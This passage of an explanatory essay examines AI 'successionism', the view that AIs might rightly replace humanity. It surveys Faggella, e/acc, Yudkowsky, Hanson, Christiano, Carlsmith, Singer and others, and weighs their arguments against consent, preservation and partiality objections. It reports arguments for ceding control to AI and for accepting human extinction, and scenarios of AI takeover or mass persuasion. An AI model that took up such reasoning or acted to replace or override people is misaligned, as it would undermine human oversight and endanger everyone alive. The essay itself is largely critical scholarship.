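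Faggella sets two main tests for such an AI. It must be conscious, and it must be "autopoietic", a word biologists use for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which he stretches to cover the continual discovery of new powers and experiences. An AI that could cure every disease but felt nothing would fail, and so would a blissful machine that never changed. He calls what is ultimately worth preserving "potentia". Shapiro, who used to believe in human replacement, says that as far as he can tell the term means "the spark of life".

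People who take the question seriously disagree about what would make an AI a worthy successor. By September 2026, Faggella had released 34 interviews on the subject on his podcast, *The Trajectory*. David Dalrymple, who until recently led a British government programme on mathematically verifiable AI, told him that the test is wisdom, meaning a grasp of what ought to be done, and that greater intelligence and power matter only if wisdom grows with them. The philosopher David Pearce considers a digital mind a contradiction in terms, so presumably no digital AI could meet his standard. Scott Alexander, in his post on Astral Codex Ten, says he would be more willing to accept AI successors if they were clearly separate individuals, so he might be less willing than Dalrymple to accept a wise hive mind. He also looks for art, science, philosophy and curiosity.

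Faggella defines a worthy successor as an AI that you would gladly prefer to humanity, so part of his conclusion, that you would prefer such an AI, is true by definition. The definition leaves open whether any AI could deserve that preference and how people would find out. The second question is difficult for Faggella because people can't check for value that lies in things they can't imagine, and any check they can make would use human standards, which he thinks are too narrow.

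He could reasonably say that people often recognise abilities beyond their own. Someone who can't follow a mathematician's proofs can still see that her bridges stand up and that other mathematicians trust her. An ape's failure to appreciate music doesn't make music worthless. These are good replies, but they support trusting an AI gradually, based on a record people can check and with the option of stopping, rather than risking the species for value that nobody can yet detect.

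Faggella's definition also doesn't require anyone to die. It concerns who determines the future, and a handover to AI could leave humans living comfortably under its control. To argue for extinction, he would need a further premise, perhaps that humans would use up resources the AI needed or hold it back. The first is the same scarcity premise that Shiller uses. However, an AI wise enough to deserve power over everything might also have the sense to leave people alone.

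### The New York symposium

Faggella has presented his argument to audiences from the AI industry. He held one "Worthy Successor" symposium in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, and told Wired that it was about "posthuman transition," not AI that serves forever as a tool. The invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025 drew staff from three major AI companies. Samuel, who described it for Vox in May 2026, reports that people from think tanks that shape the US government's AI policy also attended. She was allowed in on condition that she quoted only the keynote speakers by name.

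Faggella told the audience that they could tie all their moral hopes "eternally to 23 chromosomes" (humans have 23 pairs) or ask "the cosmic questions". The talk drew loud applause. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued instead that AI could remain a tool and help humans flourish. Faggella called him brave for entering what was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

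Over drinks afterwards, the researcher who said it would be all right if no humans survived shared a table with guests who wanted something other than replacement. Transhumanists, who hope to use technology to turn *Homo sapiens* into something better, wanted to keep some version of humanity going. A biologist hoped AI would work out how to merge with people and then take control of both its own evolution and theirs. He expected only a select group of people to survive.

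Samuel calls successionism highly influential, but her evidence can't show how many people at the companies believe in it. People can attend a symposium without agreeing with its views, as Carson did, and readers can't check remarks from unnamed people. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, gave the Wall Street Journal a more careful estimate, quoted in Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. He said there are few believers, but that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher who defended the view in the same Journal essay, doesn't run a big technology company or design its models.

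The view may also appeal to people who build AI for psychological reasons. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that those closest to the work live with a painful conflict, which grows as powerful AI approaches. They need a story in which the future will be good and they are its heroes, and successionism is one such story. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that the view is false. Opponents of successionism have a motive too, since hardly anyone wants their species to die out, and Shiller makes the same kind of accusation against them. At most, the explanation is a reason not to treat the number of believers at AI companies as evidence for the view.

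### A purpose in the universe

Effective accelerationism, often shortened to "e/acc", gives the replacement of humans the backing of physics. Its founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as "Based Beff Jezos". The movement's early writings draw on work in thermodynamics which suggests that matter driven by an outside source of energy can arrange itself so as to absorb and disperse more of that energy. On this account life is an example, intelligent life is a better one, and a civilisation of machines spreading through space would be better still. As an argument, it comes to this:

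1. The universe tends to produce ever more intelligent systems, which capture and use ever more energy.
2. People should help this tendency along.
3. Developing advanced AI as fast as possible is the best way to help.
4. So people should develop AI as fast as possible, even at humanity's expense.

Ginevra Davis's essay *The Silicon Man*, which collects Musk's remarks about bootloaders, also appeals to a cosmic purpose.

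The physics is relevant only to the first premise, and even there the step from energy to intelligence is speculative. The second premise is a value judgement, which no fact about what the universe tends to do can establish. Bodies tend to age, for example, but nobody has a duty to speed up ageing. And if the tendency were a law, it wouldn't need anyone's help. The second premise therefore has to be taken on faith, and Vox reports that Verdon himself calls e/acc a "meta-religion" and speaks of "having faith" in the universe's drive towards intelligence.

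Taking the physics literally as a measure of value also gives absurd results. *Alignment and succession*, a LessWrong post, argues against trying to maximise quantities such as entropy, which is roughly a measure of disorder, or some formal definition of intelligence. A commenter agrees and adds that if your mathematics assigns the greatest value to a uniform cloud of gas, you should be extremely sceptical of the mathematics. An accelerationist can answer that the value is in the minds, not the energy they use. But then the minds must be valuable for a reason other than their energy use, such as their happiness or their discoveries, which is Shiller's or Faggella's argument.

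Landymore notices something odd about the cosmic view of people. On this view, humanity is expendable, yet it also has the grand role of stepping stone to the universe's next rulers. A believer could hold both ideas without contradiction, since humanity could be essential until its successors arrive and unnecessary afterward. But the view lacks any reason to think that the universe has a plan in which people have a role.

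Many e/acc followers probably don't want AI to replace humanity. Samuel lists prominent people who have shown sympathy for e/acc, including the investor Marc Andreessen, who named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints" in a manifesto, and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up programme Y Combinator and put "e/acc" in his social media profile. But in the same manifesto, Andreessen celebrates humans as "the apex predator" and promises them abundance. For many such people, the label seems to mean little more than building things quickly and resisting regulation, which someone could favour purely for humanity's sake.

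The commenter on *Alignment and succession* also describes how people might come to know a future version of Claude, Anthropic's AI, as unusually compassionate, intelligent and poetic, and decide that the world would be better with such beings in place of humans. This form of successionism has no cosmic purpose and doesn't try to maximise anything. Most people seem more likely to reach the view this way than through thermodynamics, because it starts from a mind they have met. But people who admire a friend don't usually want copies of that friend to replace everyone else.

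## Would AI successors preserve anything worth having?

An AI that seems compassionate and poetic may feel nothing, and its goals may be quite different from what its admirers expect. Either would matter even to someone with no special attachment to humans, because a universe full of such machines might contain nothing good for anyone.

### A civilisation with nobody in it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined "a Disneyland without children", a society far richer and more intricate than ours in which no being is conscious.

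He thought competition could produce an economy whose output keeps rising with nobody there to enjoy it. Suppose companies employ digital minds that have hobbies, friendships and moods, as people do. A company might get the same work done more cheaply with specialised modules that pass results to one another, and its rivals would have to copy it or go out of business. If consciousness depends on how the parts of a whole mind fit together, it could disappear this way without anyone intending it.

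Whether digital minds would be like this depends on what consciousness is, and researchers are far from agreeing on that. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, cite a count of more than 200 approaches. Functionalists think consciousness depends on what the parts of a system do and how they affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. Computational functionalists add that running the right computation is enough, so a digital mind that ran it would be conscious. But a machine might do everything a person does without running that computation, just as a chess program can find the same winning move as a grandmaster by a very different process, so a functionalist can still fear Bostrom's empty society.

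Bekkers and Ciaunica hold that only a living body that keeps itself going can be a subject of experience. They imagine a world where an AI and an incubator holding a premature baby both need the only working plug. The AI says it is conscious and begs for its life, while the baby can't say anything. Bekkers and Ciaunica would unplug the AI. Many functionalists would too, because they could doubt that this particular AI runs the right computation for consciousness. The example therefore doesn't decide between functionalism and the biological view.

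The biological view also depends on an unusual use of the word "conscious". Bekkers and Ciaunica use "consciousness" to mean the process of staying alive, so on their account it continues through dreamless sleep. They compare this process to a pool, and felt experiences, such as the redness of red, to waves on it. But a planet of dreamless sleepers would be no better than Bostrom's society, because it would have no felt experiences. They argue that if a machine had felt experiences without being alive, these would be so unlike ours that we would need another word for them. But if the machine were in agony, the word would hardly matter. Even if the biological view is right, an engineered organism that kept itself alive might count as conscious, so the view excludes minds in data centres but not necessarily every artificial successor.

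Stewart (2024) argues in *The human biological advantage over AI* that even a conscious AI would be unfit to lead. He says that without a central nervous system, it would have no bodily emotion and couldn't fully understand what its actions did to others. He compares its kindness to a psychopath's imitation of empathy, which can change whenever the calculation changes. He is right that a mind could be conscious and still be cold. But he gives little argument for his claim that nobody could ever manufacture or simulate a nervous system. Nervous systems also give people hatred and the enjoyment of cruelty, so having one doesn't guarantee good ethics.

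Asking the successor whether it was conscious wouldn't settle the matter. The human writing that language models learn from is full of people describing pain, delight and the fear of death, so a model could produce similar descriptions whether or not it felt anything. Its makers can also train it to claim or deny consciousness, so a denial is no more informative. People believe one another partly because they have similar brains, and a functionalist would want comparable evidence about how the machine works. In Bekkers and Ciaunica's view, no testimony from something that isn't alive could count. Perhaps a company could train a model on text that never mentioned inner experience and see whether it raised the subject unprompted. That would be better evidence, but removing every trace of the subject from human writing would be very hard, and the result still wouldn't persuade someone with the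 biological view.

### How fragile is value?

Conscious machines might still fill the universe with something worthless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known pessimists about AI, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless whatever shapes it inherits human morals in detail, along with the standards people use to revise them. He would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't imagine, but he thinks such a future won't happen by accident.

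He describes minds that share all human values except one, to show how little would have to go wrong. A mind without boredom might replay its single best experience forever. Another might want to feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend, but not care whether it really had, and would spend eternity deluded. A third might value discovery but not experience, and would make real discoveries that nobody enjoyed.

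Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence could waste the universe by human standards without wasting it by its own. Nearly any agent has to explore a little to achieve its goals, but he thinks most would then settle on the best option they had found and repeat it. People want novelty for its own sake because evolution happened to give them that desire. A mind without it has no reason to acquire it, however clever it becomes.

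The loss from omitting one value depends on how values combine. Suppose one unit of resources is divided between happiness and novelty, and an AI cares only about happiness. If the worth of the result is the two amounts multiplied together, an even split is best and scores 0.25. A weak AI that could move only a tenth of the unit from novelty to happiness would reduce that score to 0.24. An AI with complete control would put everything into happiness and reduce it to zero. But if worth is the sum of the two amounts' square roots, so that each good has diminishing returns, an AI with complete control would still achieve about 71% of the best possible score.

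Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive because consciousness, at least, does seem necessary for anything else to have value. If nobody experiences a discovery, it seems worthless rather than just less valuable. It's much less clear that a civilisation without music or jokes would be worth nothing.

The economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, objects that our own descendants would fail Yudkowsky's test too. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a 2023 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he assumes that human culture is very plastic, that cultures have changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If he is right, people will soon have descendants with very different values, with or without AI, and may live to see those descendants hold power over them.

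In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) raises the same objection to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that nobody can predict from an AI's training what it will want once it is powerful, just as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that people would like ice cream or contraception. Hanson says this argument proves too much, because it applies to any descendants whom selection or training changes. He also doubts that joy is as rare among possible minds as they think, and he expects a long period in which people could observe AIs and reward behavior they liked.

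Hanson also makes a more hopeful argument in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He shares Moravec's view that people now pass on more through culture than through DNA. He argues that companies want AIs that can share our world, so they make AIs that tend to value things like laughter, friendship, law and liberty, and that these AIs will pass those values on to the AIs they help build. He compares fear of AI to banning people from leaving Earth in case space settlers one day outnumber those who stayed behind.

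The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses Hanson's case at length and fairly sympathetically in his 2024 essay series, *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.) But Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs that fit into a human economy will have human-like values. The pressure to fit in also comes from human customers and employers. If AI replaced them, that pressure would disappear, and Hanson's argument would be weakest in the case that successionists favour.

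The prospect of human drift doesn't make AI drift acceptable either. If our descendants' values would horrify us even after full reflection, we have reason to worry about our descendants too. Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks failed to make us more like them. Carlsmith answers that almost anyone is glad of the process that gave them their values. If people accidentally created beings devoted to maximising suffering, those beings would be glad too. He would ask whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad of how values have changed since. Perhaps Aristotle would, if a good argument could have persuaded him that slavery was wrong. But Hanson can't rely on this, because he denies that argument had much to do with the change.

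The drift in human values has also had limits. A modern audience can still weep at an Athenian tragedy, because people still love their children and fear death. Hanson thinks culture makes humans nearly as pliable as AIs, and genetic engineering could loosen the limits further. So far, though, a shared biology that AI doesn't have has limited how much human values vary.

How well we can predict what a mind will want from its training is partly an empirical question. In a reply to Hanson's post, Falk Lieder argued that the taste for ice cream was predictable because evolution gave animals crude detectors for useful things, and such detectors also respond to imitations. Engineers could look for similar errors in AI. Another reader, Erich Grunewald, answered that nobody could have deduced poetry, chess or monasticism in this way. If both are right, engineers may be able to predict that an AI's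 values will differ from the intended ones, but not what those values will be.

Yudkowsky's argument is also hard to accept when applied to people. Carlsmith has friends who would accept endlessly repeated bliss, or a pleasant life inside a simulation, and by the standard of *Value is Fragile* they would ruin the future if they ruled it. Two people who both wanted to maximise pleasure, but defined it slightly differently, might each find the other's perfect universe worthless. Someone who applied this reasoning consistently would trust only themselves, and would not trust even a future self whose values had shifted slightly. Carlsmith thinks many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. If so, value can survive some differences between minds, and we can't tell from the fragility argument alone whether it would survive the differences between people and a particular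 AI.

### Trusting minds unlike ours

In *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tried to work out which differences matter. An aligned AI, in his usage, tries to do what its operators want, but an unaligned one might still use the universe well. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. He guessed that unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about 25% of the value people lose by failing to build an aligned one, though he said more thought might move the figure to 0% or above 90%.

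People who expect to be happy with whatever AI does often think of AIs as being like children. Christiano says it would be just as accurate to compare them to corporations, and asks readers to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxy in pursuit of profit. He also argues that an AI might be worth caring about, because it can suffer or enjoy things, and still not want anything good. Compassion is a reason to treat such an AI well, but not to let it decide what happens to everything else. He worries that companies will be able to build AIs that seem more human than humans do, so that anyone who doubted them would look like a monster.

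*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) argues that pessimists rely on a stereotype of a machine that wants only paperclips or has random preferences. The criticism is fair, since AIs that learn from human culture are unlikely to want random things. But a profit-maximiser's preferences aren't random either, and its civilisation could still be worthless.

Christiano thinks some unaligned minds would be good successors, and he defends this with a thought experiment he calls insane. Suppose people simulated an Earth until evolution produced a civilisation there, then gave that civilisation control of the real world. Nobody would have designed it to obey, but it would have arisen much as we did, and it's hard to believe that its lives would be worth less if, say, its planet were 10% smaller than ours. If every civilisation did this, they would in effect be swapping worlds, which he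 thinks is better for everyone than each running a 10% risk of extinction. To stop ruthless civilisations from taking advantage, the simulators would first check that the simulated civilisation would do the same for others.

He admits that this is a hopeless way to build an AI. Still, the argument makes it plausible that a mind can be a good successor without being under human control, as long as its history is enough like ours. But companies make today's AIs by a very different process, so the argument gives little reason to think those AIs would be good successors.

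How much trust is reasonable also depends on how much power the other mind will have. Carlsmith notes that a libertarian and a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, can agree about many ordinary choices but would want very different universes if they could rearrange every atom. People with different values mostly get along because they don't have that power over each other. Rules also let us live alongside minds we wouldn't want in charge. For example, a neighbour may keep a dull hobby in his own backyard, even if another use of the space would give more pleasure, but he may not torture people there.

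Laws need enforcement, however, and Carlsmith thinks Hanson assumes too much in expecting them to protect people once AIs hold most of the hard power. One reader replying to Carlsmith objects that AIs needn't unite against humans, just as clever people have never joined forces to overthrow everyone else. Divisions among AIs would help humans only if some AIs had a reason to defend them.

To warn against too much trust, Carlsmith tells the story of Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist who treated grizzly bears very gently until one ate him. The story shows that a creature can deserve respect and still be lethal. But Carlsmith is nearly as worried about people who conclude that they must control everything themselves. Someone determined to fill the universe with the happiest possible beings would have much the same reason to take existing people apart for materials as an AI determined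 to make paperclips.

### What competition and design would produce

Scott Alexander wants AI successors to have consciousness, which he lists first, as well as individuality, art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Some of these are more likely than others to appear even if nobody aims for them.

Competition would produce conscious AIs only if consciousness came with being effective. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander hopes consciousness is a basic feature of processing information, in which case anything clever enough to outcompete us would have it. But he notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and existing AIs have nothing like them. Consciousness evolved in animals, which suggests that it was useful in brains, or a by-product of something useful, but computers might do the same work without it. Designers can't easily add it deliberately, because they don't know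 what produces it, and a company may prefer not to own workers that can suffer.

Designers could more easily produce individuals, by giving AIs separate memories and goals. Alexander points out that there are already millions of instances of models such as GPT, though he isn't sure whether a crowd of them would be more like a nation or a hive mind. Competition might favour the hive, because copies that trust one another completely would waste less effort on bargaining and policing. But even a wise and happy hive would lose friendship, which takes more than one person, and would have nobody else to point out its mistakes.

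Science is the item on the list most likely to survive. Even a paperclip-maximiser would study physics, and the parts of philosophy that help with making decisions, but only for as long as the results helped it make paperclips. Yudkowsky expects most minds to stop exploring fairly soon, but that seems most likely for a mind with no rivals in a world that has stopped surprising it. Where rivals keep changing, an agent that stops exploring will fall behind. Competition might therefore preserve a kind of curiosity even while it made minds harsher in other ways.

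Art looks the most vulnerable. Alexander suggests that much of it comes from the urge to show off, and that music may be a by-product of how human brains work. AIs that could inspect one another's code would have less need to show off. Models that learn from human art will keep producing it as long as customers ask for it, but that doesn't mean they will care about it. Carlsmith says that in a contest for power, anyone willing to give up something good for an advantage is more likely to win. If AIs do keep art, it will probably be because someone gave them a love of it and then protected them from competitors that had none.

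A successor could have everything on the list and still be unacceptable because of how it took over. Alexander imagines a fleet of conscious, highly advanced aliens on its way to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. He thinks people should use any trick they can find to defeat it, and that beings who would do this are "not as superior to us as they think". He would be most willing to accept an AI successor that didn't want to replace us by force.

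### Before calling an AI worthy

Someone considering a particular AI as a successor would want a theory of consciousness supported by evidence from beings already known to be conscious, and evidence from the AI's workings that it met the theory's conditions. They would also want to know whether its experiences were good or bad, since a civilisation of miserable machines would be worse than one of machines that felt nothing. Good behaviour in tests would be some evidence about its values, but the tests would have to show what it did when it believed nobody could correct it. A kind AI might build successors that weren't kind, especially under pressure from rivals, so the person would need some reason to expect its values to last.

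Christiano's gamble gives a rough idea of how sure they should be. If a future with an aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble's 10% risk of extinction makes it worth 0.9. Giving control to a candidate that would either do as well as an aligned AI or produce nothing of value is then better only if its chance of success is above 90%. If failure meant a universe with a lot of suffering, worth −0.5, the chance would have to be above about 93%. But if trying to build an aligned AI carried a 50% risk of extinction, and a failed successor would be worth 0, any chance above 50% would be enough.

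Christiano would rather build an aligned AI, if he could, than an unaligned one that was probably a good successor, because people would then keep control. They could take more time to work out whether the successor was a good one, and could still hand over control later.

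## Is it a prejudice to want the future to stay human?

Someone could believe that an AI was conscious, happy and kind, and still not want it to take humanity's place. Larry Page called this attitude "speciesist". The term comes from the debate about animals, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in the 1970s. Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Singer argues that the same pain is equally bad whether a pig or a child feels it, and that species is no more relevant than race or sex.

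If machines can feel, the same argument covers them. Singer told Big Think that if robots were really conscious and self-aware, we should give their interests as much weight as anyone's. He says people once cared only about their own tribe, then about their nation and race, and later about all human beings. He wants that concern to extend to every creature that can feel.

Singer (2015), in *The Most Good You Can Do*, applies this impartiality to replacement. He writes that the replacement of our species by another form of conscious intelligent life would be "not in itself, impartially considered, catastrophic". Even if machines killed every living human, he argues, this would be a very small part of the loss that Parfit and Bostrom fear, the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth. Singer cares most about whether AI would promote the well-being of all sentient beings, including itself.

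Giving AI interests equal weight doesn't by itself justify replacing humans. A person's interest in staying alive still counts for as much as it did before the AI arrived. Someone can think that a stranger's happiness matters as much as a neighbour's without thinking it would be fine to swap the neighbour for a happier stranger. To think that, they would also have to believe that only the total amount of well-being matters. Shiller's argument for replacement needs something close to that belief, and people can reject the belief without being speciesists.

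Some people defend a preference for humans, and their arguments justify different things. Someone can want humanity to continue without dismissing the suffering of an AI.

### Taking our own side

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that people could side with humanity without apologising for it. In *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published after his death in 2003, he argues that there is no cosmic point of view from which humans are important or unimportant. People who rush to save strangers from a burning building simply because they are human needn't believe that humans matter more to the universe, only that they matter more "to us". If Williams is right, Faggella's invitation to ask "the cosmic questions" is a mistake, because nobody has the point of view from which he wants people to answer them.

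Critics reply that "she's one of us" isn't a reason, and that only qualities such as self-awareness or rationality could justify special treatment. Williams asks why those qualities should count. If they count because we value them, then being human can count too, since we also value human beings. If they count because the universe is better for containing them, the argument again depends on the cosmic point of view. The philosopher Ned Hettinger objects in his teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, that nobody needs a cosmic viewpoint to think suffering is bad, since ethics can start from that judgment. That seems right, but it leaves each side with a starting point that it can't prove to the other.

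Racists also favour "one of us", but Williams argued that when they had to justify themselves, they usually made false claims about intelligence or character, whereas "it's a human being" serves as a reason without any such support. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu answers that this difference is accidental, since racists could appeal to race alone and people who favour humans could offer bad excuses, such as that only humans have souls. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, and that Williams admitted the difference doesn't prove that favouring humans isn't a prejudice. Savulescu's argument is still the stronger one on the question of justification, because a person who favoured white people without any false theory about anyone else would still be doing wrong.

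Williams also pointed out that oppressed people eventually speak for themselves, while animals never will, so humans will always have to act as their trustees. His defence of favouring humans is therefore weaker when applied to AI than to animals, because an AI could ask for a justification and understand the answer. If the AI were conscious, "because we're human" might sound to it much as "because we're white" has sounded to people who aren't white.

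Williams tested his view by imagining aliens who are wiser and better than we are and who conclude that the universe would be better off without us. *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a post on Speaking of Research, a site that defends animal experiments, repeats the question he thought remained: "Which side are you on?" Williams suspected that people who reject the human prejudice might join the aliens, because they would have to treat their own reluctance as one more self-serving bias. He compared those who resisted to a people defending its culture against another group that wants to dominate or absorb it. Singer has answered that people ask this question in wartime to make doubt look like treason, and that the right side is whichever does what is right.

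On Williams's view, people may therefore side with humanity even against successors who would be better off, but they have no duty to do so. As Grau notes, Williams has no real argument against someone who values sentience but not humanity as such. Williams also didn't think that loyalty to humans excuses indifference to other creatures. He saw sympathy for animals as a human disposition that we have reason to extend, and someone who shared his view could extend that sympathy to machines.

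### Keeping what we have

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a reason that doesn't involve taking sides. In *Rescuing Conservatism*, he argued that when something valuable exists, we have reason to keep that very thing, not just to maintain the amount of value in the world. Suppose a town could replace a beautiful old library with a slightly more beautiful one. Someone who cared only about the total value would replace it. On Cohen's view, this person values only the library's beauty, not the library itself. Cohen was a socialist who had no wish to conserve injustice, and his argument applies only to things worth having.

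The argument for keeping valuable things that already exist holds up well against the comparison with racism, because it doesn't depend on who is making it. An alien or an AI could recognise that humanity is valuable, and would then have the same reason to keep it. Once there were AIs with valuable lives, the argument would also give people a reason not to replace them with a better model or with more humans.

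The weakness of this argument is that Cohen would give up only a limited amount of value to keep what exists. His argument favours keeping humanity if our successors would be only slightly better off, but it might not if there would be trillions of them, all living far better lives than ours. Keeping a few thousand humans on a reserve might also satisfy it, though part of humanity's value may be that people run their own affairs, and a reserve wouldn't preserve that.

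The philosopher Samuel Scheffler developed the idea of the "collective afterlife" that Danaher uses. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He also considers the scenario in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people can no longer have babies. Nobody dies sooner in either case, but Scheffler expects that many people would lose heart and stop caring about much of what they do. He concludes that in some ways the survival of people who haven't been born yet matters more to us than our own, because we live contentedly knowing that we will die, but might not if we knew that humanity was about to end.

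He adds in a later book that valuing something partly means wanting it to last. If humans disappeared, there would be "no more beautiful singing or graceful dancing", and no more friendship, jokes or family celebrations.

A racist could try to use this argument. He might find his work pointless if his country's future citizens weren't white, and the proper response would be that he should care about something better. So an attachment doesn't justify anything just because people's sense of purpose depends on it. We first have to judge whether the attachment is a good one, as love of singing and friendship clearly is.

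Whether better-off successors would meet Scheffler's concern depends on what they did with their lives. Much of what he values would survive if they made music, told jokes and carried on our unfinished work. But if they were blissfully happy and had no interest in any of it, their happiness wouldn't restore the point of what people are doing now. Some projects also need humans in particular. Someone who records a dying language hopes that people will speak it again, and a machine that stored the recordings perfectly wouldn't fulfil that hope. None of this is a reason to ignore what happens to AIs.

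### Love of one's own kind

In *Why I am not a successionist*, the AI researcher Nina Panickssery concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans. She opposes replacing humanity because she prefers her own kind, a preference she says is hardwired in her. She also prefers her family to randomly chosen people with similar traits, and she wouldn't agree to kill or sterilise her relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder people, however much happier those people were. She doesn't expect strangers to prefer her family to their own, but she thinks most people share an interest in being free to prefer their own families and in the survival of the species.

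The appeal to biology is the weakest part of this argument. One reader answered that he has a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. He also pointed out that people can love those who aren't their kin, and said he could imagine a successor that inspired the love people feel for their grandchildren.

Singer might reject even the preference for family. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* recounts his admiration for the physician Paul Farmer, who thought it a "failure of empathy" to love his own daughter more than other children. Few parents would accept that standard. If impartiality requires it, their rejection is some evidence against being impartial about everything.

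But Panickssery's example doesn't isolate partiality, because it would also be wrong to kill or sterilise a stranger's relatives. A cleaner case is a couple who would rather have a child of their own than pay a company to create a happier artificial one, which most people would say they may do. Parents may also read bedtime stories only to their own children, but they may not steal the neighbours' medicine. If love of humanity works in the same way, it allows people to have descendants and leave them a world to live in, but not to make AIs suffer for human convenience.

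Family love usually grows out of a shared life, and nobody shares a life with eight billion strangers, or with people who will be born a thousand years from now. In that respect humanity is more like a race than a family. Panickssery would probably answer that she cares about descent. She accepts very gradual change, as long as each generation comes from the one before and endorses the next, and she values every generation for itself, whatever it leads to. She even thinks, with some uncertainty, that she might edit herself gene by gene into her own remote descendant if she could seriously reflect on each step. This separates her view from racism, because a person's descendants can belong to any race. It also means her loyalty isn't strictly to *Homo sapiens*.

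### People who haven't agreed

People can object to replacement without being partial to humans. Most living people haven't agreed to it, and killing or sterilising them would violate rights they have whatever their species. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asks whether a Native American would be racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out Native Americans, and he thinks that would be a really strange way to use the word. He appeals to basic rights to life, liberty and property, which the colonists would violate however advanced they were. The same objection would apply if people tried to wipe out conscious AIs.

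A strictly impartial person can accept part of this. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a consistent utilitarian should have no inherent preference for biological humans over equally valuable AIs. It also accepts that replacement would be a moral disaster for everyone alive when it happened. For a utilitarian, the successors' happiness outweighs that disaster if there are enough of them. Someone who thinks people have a right not to be killed would deny that other beings' happiness could justify killing them.

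Shiller's plan avoids killing, but some people might not want humanity to dwindle. They would have a veto over their own lives and fertility, because a couple who want a baby don't need the majority's permission. They could also fairly claim enough land and other resources to raise the child, but they couldn't make anyone else have children. If nearly everyone freely preferred artificial offspring, the rest would lose something but wouldn't be wronged. In practice, some communities would almost certainly refuse, so a process that respected everyone's consent would probably end in coexistence.

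Agreement would also have to be genuine. Torres imagines a superintelligence so persuasive that it convinces everyone to stop having children. If all its arguments were sound, Torres thinks, people who care only about suffering and early death should have no objection. But an AI that persuasive could presumably succeed with bad arguments too, and its audience might be unable to tell the difference.

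Companies that build dangerous AI already impose a risk on people who never accepted it. Requiring everyone's consent to every risk would be too strict, since it would forbid air travel and most power stations. But after a plane crash, other people are still alive to change the rules. The case for asking the public first is much stronger when the possible harm is everyone's death, and stronger still when a developer considers that outcome acceptable.

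If replacement really were voluntary, the consent objection would disappear. The comparison with racism would then be most awkward for anyone who still opposed replacement, because they would resemble a person who objects to a peaceful change in their country's ethnic make-up. They could reply that a country can change its ethnic make-up without losing any kind of human life, while a world of machines might lose a great deal. But if the machines had friendship, music and curiosity in abundance, that reply would fail, and the objector would have to rely on loyalty or on Cohen's reason for keeping what exists.

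### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres's 2025 analysis helps to sort these objections by separating going extinct, a process that happens to people, from being extinct, the condition of there being no people afterwards. Philosophers separate dying from being dead in much the same way. The consent objection concerns only the process, while Cohen's argument concerns mainly the condition, because what he wants to keep would be gone even if the process were gentle.

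The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought human extinction could be terrible even if the process of dying out harmed nobody. He saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy, but he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Torres, who counts only the harm done by the process, broadly disagrees. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a conclusion similar to Torres's. She argues that nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allowed extinction if it did no involuntary harm to the interests of anyone alive.

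Even for Torres, extinction would differ from other disasters in more than size. In an ordinary catastrophe, people can tell one another that it isn't the end of the world. If they knew that it was, many would probably feel a despair that no previous disaster had caused. So Scheffler's scenarios matter even to someone who sees nothing bad about an empty Earth, because the last generation would have to live through them.

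The ancient philosopher Epicurus held that death can't harm us, because when it comes we no longer exist. Someone who agreed with him, and cared only about harm, might find nothing bad in an AI that killed everyone so suddenly and painlessly that nobody noticed. Most people think death does harm the person who dies, by taking away the life they would have had. Under the consent objection, the killing would be wrong whether or not death is a harm.

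The distinction also applies to people who think a world without humans would be better. David Benatar, a philosopher who believes that coming into existence is always a harm, accepts extinction only if people bring it about by choosing not to reproduce. He would therefore join Singer's critics in objecting to an AI that killed everyone. Torres points out that even futurists who would count the AI as a new form of humanity could agree that the deaths of more than eight billion people were a catastrophe, though one closer to genocide than to the end of everything.

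### How people judge extinction

Psychologists have tested whether people care more about the deaths human extinction would cause or the future it would prevent. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) first asked 183 Americans whether extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. People who expected a better future tended to think extinction would be worse.

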